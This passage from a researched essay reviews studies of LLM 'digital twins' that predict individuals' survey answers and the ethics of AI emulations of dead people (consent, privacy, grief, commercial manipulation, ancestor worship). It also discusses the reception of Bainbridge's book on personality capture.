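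Personal data did not help the model predict participants' choices in economic games, such as how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the fullest records, which included two hours of conversation and a long survey, missed the real choices by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographic details missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible.

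*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset that other researchers can use to run similar tests. It contains answers to 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.4 hours on the surveys, including a retest. Digital twins based on these answers predicted each person's responses in classic experiments on judgement and in a study of what people would buy at various prices. They scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people's own retest answers and 59.2% for random answers. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so the scores aren't comparable with the exact matches in the table.

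Some of the errors resemble the surgeon's missing theory. One experiment asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after suggesting a high or low number that tends to pull guesses towards it. Nearly 99% of the twins gave the right answer, 54. Another experiment described a flu that kills 10% of those affected and a vaccine that kills 5%. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. A model with more knowledge than the person, or cooler reasoning, must still answer as the person would to be a good likeness, and these twins often failed to do so.

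### Matching a group and matching a person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the same twins a harder test by inviting the people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, in which 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm. To calculate accuracy, they divided the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833.

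The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. The model scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 with no personal information. Adding several hundred answers to the demographic facts therefore raised accuracy by 0.002, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

Good averages can conceal failures like this. Suppose half of a group rates a new tax 2 out of 7 and the other half rates it 6. If every twin answers 4, the average is right but every twin is wrong by two points. Even if half the twins answer 2 and half answer 6, matching the spread of opinion, the answers may be matched to the wrong people. Such mismatches may not matter to a company that wants to know how many customers will like a product. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026), which uses Twin-2K-500 by default, also accepts invented respondents who represent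 a segment of the population rather than a particular person. But a widow who wants to talk to her husband needs his twin to answer as he would have.

Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins. To show how this differs from accuracy, they give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are equally accurate, but the second has a higher correlation because it puts the two people in the right order.

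The full records helped on this measure, raising the average correlation to 0.20 from the 0.15 obtained with demographic facts. This is still weak, since the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome. The twins varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

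### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The two research groups seem to disagree. In the rerun by Park and colleagues, personal data improved predictions of survey answers by 12 percentage points over demographic details, and the twins agreed more often with the person they were modeled on than with a generic simulation. Peng and colleagues found almost no gain in accuracy, and their twins agreed more often with the generic simulation. The choice of model may partly explain the difference, since Peng and colleagues mainly used the older GPT-4.1, but they did no better overall with several others, including Gemini 3 Pro. The scoring may matter too, because partial credit rewards a twin for staying near the middle of the scale.

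The most likely explanation is the choice of questions. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people also discuss when they tell their life stories. Even after the researchers had removed overlapping questions, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten scored items and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten. The twins' records covered the new studies' questions much less directly. The economic games fit this pattern, since they too were very different from anything in the interviews, and personal data didn't help there either. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, but if this explanation is right, a record is most useful for questions similar to those it already answers.

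That is a serious limit for personality emulation, because a great-grandchild who consults an emulation will often ask about something the dead person never considered. Broader capture might help, and Bainbridge's programs cover far more subjects than either set of twins. Bainbridge would be an excellent test subject, since a biographical note in his 2008 article calls him the first human being to have answered 100,000 questionnaire questions. A twin built from most of those answers could show whether tens of thousands of extra answers help with situations that none of them mention.

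Work in 2026 has moved towards using records that people made for other purposes, which are the kind most of the dead leave behind. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds twins from an existing socio-economic survey and treats every twin as a "lossy representation" that need only be close enough to be useful. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses interviews in the public domain and notes that the field lacks datasets and agreed tests for simulating real individuals at scale.

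These tests can be adapted for someone who has died. A researcher could give the model most of the person's papers, hold back the rest, and ask it what the person thought about the events described in the withheld papers. Private letters or diaries would be best, because they are less likely to be in the model's training data. Lucy's books have been online for years, so a model may already have been trained on the story of the lamp.

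## Ethical questions and the book's reception

Even if an emulation passed such a test, it could still be unclear whether the emulation was in any sense the dead person, or whether anyone had the right to make it. Bainbridge has written about both questions in essays from before and after the 2014 book.

### Survivor, successor or imitation

In 2006 Bainbridge let each person decide whether survival lay in their deeds, their soul or the memories of others. This is good advice about what to record, but a person's choice doesn't determine whether they survive. A man may be glad that an agent will run his charity after he dies, but the agent's work won't keep him alive. If souls don't move into computers, expecting them to won't help the believer. Bainbridge seems to have partly accepted this, because he called being remembered the "weakest form of immortality", and that ranking makes little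 sense if each person's own standard is the only one.

Martine Rothblatt of Terasem makes a much stronger claim in *Virtually Human* (2014). As Sparrow and Zhang summarise it in *(Re)animating the ancestors* (2025), an emulation with rich enough data about someone would respond exactly as that person would and would also become self-conscious, a "mind clone" of the original. Sparrow and Zhang think it "highly unlikely" that emulations will be conscious. They don't argue for this judgement, but their ethical concerns don't depend on it, because an emulation that only appears conscious can still affect the people who talk to it.

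The evidence doesn't yet support even the first part of Rothblatt's claim, since digital twins built from hundreds of answers track their originals only weakly. Even perfect imitation wouldn't prove the second part. Hurtado Hurtado (2023), in *Towards a postmortal society of virtualised ancestors?*, describes a future "Virtual Deceased Person" that would display emotions accurately without feeling any. He says that neither mind nor body would continue from the original to the simulation, but he thinks the living might still treat it as a partial person because it would keep up the dead person's side of a relationship.

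Even if an emulation were conscious, that would not settle whether it was the same person as the original. Suppose a company switched on a conscious emulation of a woman while she was still alive. There would then be two of them, and she would have no obvious reason to expect to wake up as the machine when she died. At a Terasem colloquium in July 2025, Stefano Vaj argued that anyone who counts destructive teleportation as travel must also accept mind uploading. In destructive teleportation, a machine destroys the traveller's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Someone could agree with Vaj and still deny that a person can survive through questionnaire answers, because a set of ratings and anecdotes is far from an identical copy. The emulations that exist now are imitations. A later one that competently continued somebody's work might be called a successor, even if it were not conscious.

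A year after the book came out, Bainbridge wrote that data about the dead could one day give robots human personalities, but that it was "unclear why living persons would wish to share this planet with them". He suggested more modest uses in history and the arts.

### Consent and privacy

Using the dead in history raises its own problems. In 2025 Bainbridge described in Terasem's journal how he wrote *Sister Ohio*, a biography of his great-grandmother Lucy. Writing as an academic sociologist of religion, he felt he had to tell the truth, so he published "private facts that the deceased people would have wished to keep secret". One secret concerned her husband, William, whose mind had declined. After William died, his son, the surgeon, dissected his brain to look for a biological cause and apparently found none.

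The historian's case for discussing William's decline is strong, since everyone involved died long ago and a biography that left it out would mislead readers. But an emulation goes further than a biography. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, point out that someone might be happy for relatives to read a diary but not for an AI to use it to generate new statements in the writer's name. Bainbridge told the story of the dissection under his own name and can answer for it. An emulation of William that discussed his decline with strangers would attribute to him a confession he never made.

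A biographer also chooses which secrets to publish, but what a chatbot reveals depends on what people ask it. One of the legitimate fears listed in *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025) is that an avatar might accidentally reveal what the dead person meant to keep private.

Private material can reach a chatbot in small steps. In 1979 Bainbridge's aunt, Barbara McIntosh, recorded her parents' sayings in an unpublished document for close relatives. The family posted it in a private Facebook group in 2018. Bainbridge later uploaded the 4,767 words from his grandmother June to ChatGPT and published some of the results in Terasem's journal. June had died in 1967, so nobody could ask her permission. The material was harmless, but the chatbot spoiled her joke that you can tell an actor at a wedding because he "looks more like a wedding guest than anyone else". In the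 chatbot's version, actors blend in so well that nobody can tell them from the other guests.

Spitale and Germani treat out-of-character statements as a possible offence against the dead person's dignity. One remedy they consider is to let an avatar say only things drawn from the person's recorded words. That would have saved June's joke, but such an avatar could hardly answer new questions, and answering them is the purpose of an emulation.

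Bainbridge sometimes presumes consent. His grandfather, a surgeon, published 11 books and about 100 articles or chapters, and Bainbridge predicts that he would be happy to see them combined into "Doctor-B", a simulation that anyone could ask for medical advice. This is a plausible guess about a man who wanted to be famous, but Bainbridge would also like to build the simulation himself. The guess also leaves open what kind of simulation his grandfather would have accepted. He might have objected to a faithful Doctor-B that recommended bowel surgery for some mental illnesses, or to a safe one that disowned a theory he had promoted.

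Sparrow and Zhang consider whether emulating a dead relative requires consent at all. We don't normally ask permission before putting a dead relative's photograph on the mantelpiece, and the same may go for an animated version on an altar. They note a possible reply, that the person presumably agreed to the photograph while alive, whereas relatives usually make an emulation after the death. A simpler reply is that a photograph, unlike an emulation, doesn't produce new statements. Sparrow and Zhang also ask whether an emulation should be faithful, idealised or shaped to suit the descendants' psychological needs, but they don't settle the question.

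The law gives little guidance, since the European Union's data-protection rules exclude the dead, as Spitale and Germani note. They discuss Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's proposed principle of "mutual consent", which requires the agreement of both the dead person and the user. Massive questionnaires are a good way to meet the first requirement. A person who spends 61 hours rating statements for an archive knows that it exists and can say what it is for, whereas someone whose old text messages are uploaded by a relative may be able to do neither. But the archive will also describe other people, and the person's consent doesn't cover them. A thousand episodes from a woman's life might include her husband's drinking or her sister's abortion.

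Relatives can be on either side of these disputes. When fans made an avatar of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, his parents said it "exposed scars" and that nobody had asked their permission. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, commissioned an AI version of their son so they could hear his voice again. They later let a journalist interview it in public as part of their campaign for gun control.

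A person's recorded refusal to be emulated after death should outweigh what relatives want. If the person left no record of their wishes, private use of an emulation within the family is easier to defend than public use, because fewer people can be misled and those who knew the person can object. Historians can still publish their findings under their own names.

### Comfort and deception

Bainbridge's family once did something close to what these chatbots do. A house fire in 1965 killed his parents and sister. His grandmother June, then in her eighties and somewhat senile, never learned that her son was dead. Over the following months, her daughter repeatedly read his old letters to her, pretending they had just arrived. In Terasem's journal, Bainbridge cites this as an example of how uncertain the ethics of sharing family information can be.

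June couldn't have retained the truth, so the pretence may have been the kindest choice. But most people who talk to an emulation know that it is one. Sparrow and Zhang argue that these people probably need to deceive themselves a little to get much out of the conversation. This gives designers a reason to encourage self-deception, which Sparrow and Zhang consider wrong on the face of it. They concede that this objection may be unfair to emulations if ancestor worship already involves some self-deception.

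Another worry is that emulations make it harder to let go. Sparrow and Zhang cite the philosopher Adam Buben, who follows Kierkegaard in holding that an authentic relationship to a loved one's death requires awareness of their absence. Spitale and Germani, however, cite earlier work in which nearly 96% of people kept up some bond with the dead, for instance through dreams or by talking at a grave. A chatbot might be another way to do this, but unlike a grave, it answers back and depends on subscribers.

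### A trial with sixteen mourners

Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, tested reactions to "generative ghosts", AI representations of dead people that produce new content. They knew of no earlier study in which users had tried one. Their 16 participants, aged 22 to 50, had lost a relative or friend between less than one year and more than twenty years earlier. Each participant wrote a brief description of the dead person's character and way of talking, chatted by text for about twenty minutes with each of two ghosts, in random order, and was then interviewed.

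One ghost spoke in the first person as the dead person, which the researchers call reincarnation. The other spoke about the dead person in the third person, which they call representation. For both ghosts, a researcher pasted participants' messages into GPT-4, lightly edited the replies and sent them back. Participants knew about this operator, and each reply took 60 to 90 seconds.

Participants generally found the first-person ghost more vivid and believable. One woman said she was "getting the closure I needed so bad". Another remembered her grandmother promising to visit her after death, thanked the ghost for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. The third-person ghost suited some people better. One of them found it closer to her grandmother, who had always talked at her and never with her.

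Several participants began calling the narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself, even though it was labelled as a simulation, it talked about the dead person in the third person, and a researcher was on camera. This matters for regulation because a common proposal is to label emulations clearly as simulations. The participants may have understood what they were doing, but a label evidently doesn't determine how people treat an emulation.

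Participants also cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. One man's stepfather's ghost got the stepfather's background right, but the man lost faith in it over a single greeting his stepfather would never have used. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge an emulation's fidelity by asking the family. The ghosts had only the mourners' own descriptions to work from, so any convincing detail either came from the mourner or was a lucky guess. People often asked about things they had forgotten or never known. The ghost could only make up an answer, which a grandson might easily remember later as a fact about his grandfather.

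Many participants worried about dependence, though more often for other people than for themselves. One participant's brother was still asking, months later, how the dead woman could have done this to him, and she feared he would become addicted to looking for an answer. The study can't show how likely that is, because it lasted one session and included only people willing to try a ghost. Manning and colleagues call for longer studies. Comparing ghosts with something simpler, such as writing a letter to the dead person, would also help show how much of the comfort comes from the AI.

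### Who controls the emulation

A mourner may tell an emulation things he would tell nobody else. Sparrow and Zhang point out that he may trust a machine with his dead mother's voice as he trusted her, while the system behind it collects what he says and may pass it on. Grieving people also find it harder to notice when a conversation is steering them towards a purchase. Spitale and Germani imagine a company that builds an avatar of someone's grandfather without being asked, then offers it to the family for $9.99 a month.

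When Bainbridge proposed a Center for Personality Transfer in 2006, he left open whether it should be a for-profit corporation, a professional service or a non-profit cooperative. The danger of manipulation is a good reason to prefer the cooperative, or at least to keep the archive separate from any company that sells conversations with it. If a company holds the only copy of a relative's archive, it can raise its prices freely because the family can't switch providers without a copy of their own.

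### Automated remembering

Sparrow and Zhang's most original argument concerns Chinese ancestor worship, in which families honour the dead before inscribed tablets and portraits. They expect emulations to join the tablets and portraits, either on tablet computers at physical shrines or as avatars at online ones. Spitale and Germani report that Chinese start-ups have already sold simple avatars that move and speak for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars.

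One Confucian objection is that relying on an avatar to remember one's parents is disrespectful. Sparrow and Zhang reply that the same objection would apply to photographs and even shrines. They worry instead that an emulation does much of the remembering for people, whereas a photograph prompts them to remember. For Confucians, a ritual's value depends on the attitude of the person performing it, and sincere performance cultivates filial piety, the love and respect owed to parents and ancestors. If a machine keeps the ancestor vivid, the descendants may lose the virtue the ritual was meant to develop. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi made a similar point about space exploration at the Terasem colloquium. A forklift is the sensible choice for someone who just wants to move heavy objects, but it is useless to someone lifting them to get stronger.

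Emulations might also distort memory. Children know their parents at many ages, but an emulation usually presents a parent at only one, and because it talks, it may displace memories of the others. Bainbridge's advice to record people repeatedly through life would help if someone also built emulations of the earlier versions. An online shrine lets scattered relatives take part but removes a reason for them to meet.

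The argument about remembering is strongest for spouses and children. A great-granddaughter has no memories of the dead person to neglect, and a conversation might lead her to the letters. The argument is also weaker against Bainbridge's game characters than against chatbots, because playing his great-uncle involved a good deal of remembering. He had to search family papers and work out what the man would have enjoyed.

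Philosophical Daoists have other reasons for doubt. They prize spontaneity, see death as natural, like the change of seasons, and tend to find Confucian ritual artificial. In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a gardener refuses to use a labour-saving device for drawing water because machines lead to a "machine heart". He would presumably consider a ritual performed with an avatar worse than either a ritual or a machine alone. Religious Daoists may be more tempted, since their tradition has long sought immortality through alchemy and used amulets to control spirits. These arguments concern what adherents ought to think, and Sparrow and Zhang acknowledge that the actual effects on families need to be researched.

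### Reviews and citations

Searches for reviews of *Personality Capture and Emulation*, including in *Computing Reviews* and *Choice*, found none. Later scholars have cited Bainbridge, but often for other works. *Survival as a Digital Ghost*, for example, cites his 2003 article. Hurtado Hurtado's 2020 master's thesis, *The futures of social practices of interaction*, cites a 2013 work by Bainbridge as an example of interest in digital immortality among gaming communities. Hurtado Hurtado's 2023 article on virtual ancestors doesn't cite Bainbridge, although the subject is closely related.

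Sparrow and Zhang come closest to engaging with the book. They cite "Bainbridge, 2014" twice, once on whether an emulation is an imitation or a human mind in a new medium, and once alongside Rothblatt's claim about immortality. Bainbridge published two books in 2014, but the topic suggests they mean this one rather than his guide to playing dead relatives in games. They treat both questions as open and don't discuss his questionnaires or data.

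Bainbridge's broader claim had attracted some notice before the book appeared. In *Cyberimmortality and the future of the soul*, Cimino (2006) told readers of the newsletter *Religion Watch* about Bainbridge's view that cognitive science and information technology together threaten the belief that people need God to save their souls.

Specialised monographs often go unreviewed, so the lack of reviews is weak evidence about the book's quality. Without reviews, the most useful short assessment may be Bainbridge's own. He wrote in 2014 that the book offered "many examples of computerized personality capture, and a few" of how one might emulate a dead person.
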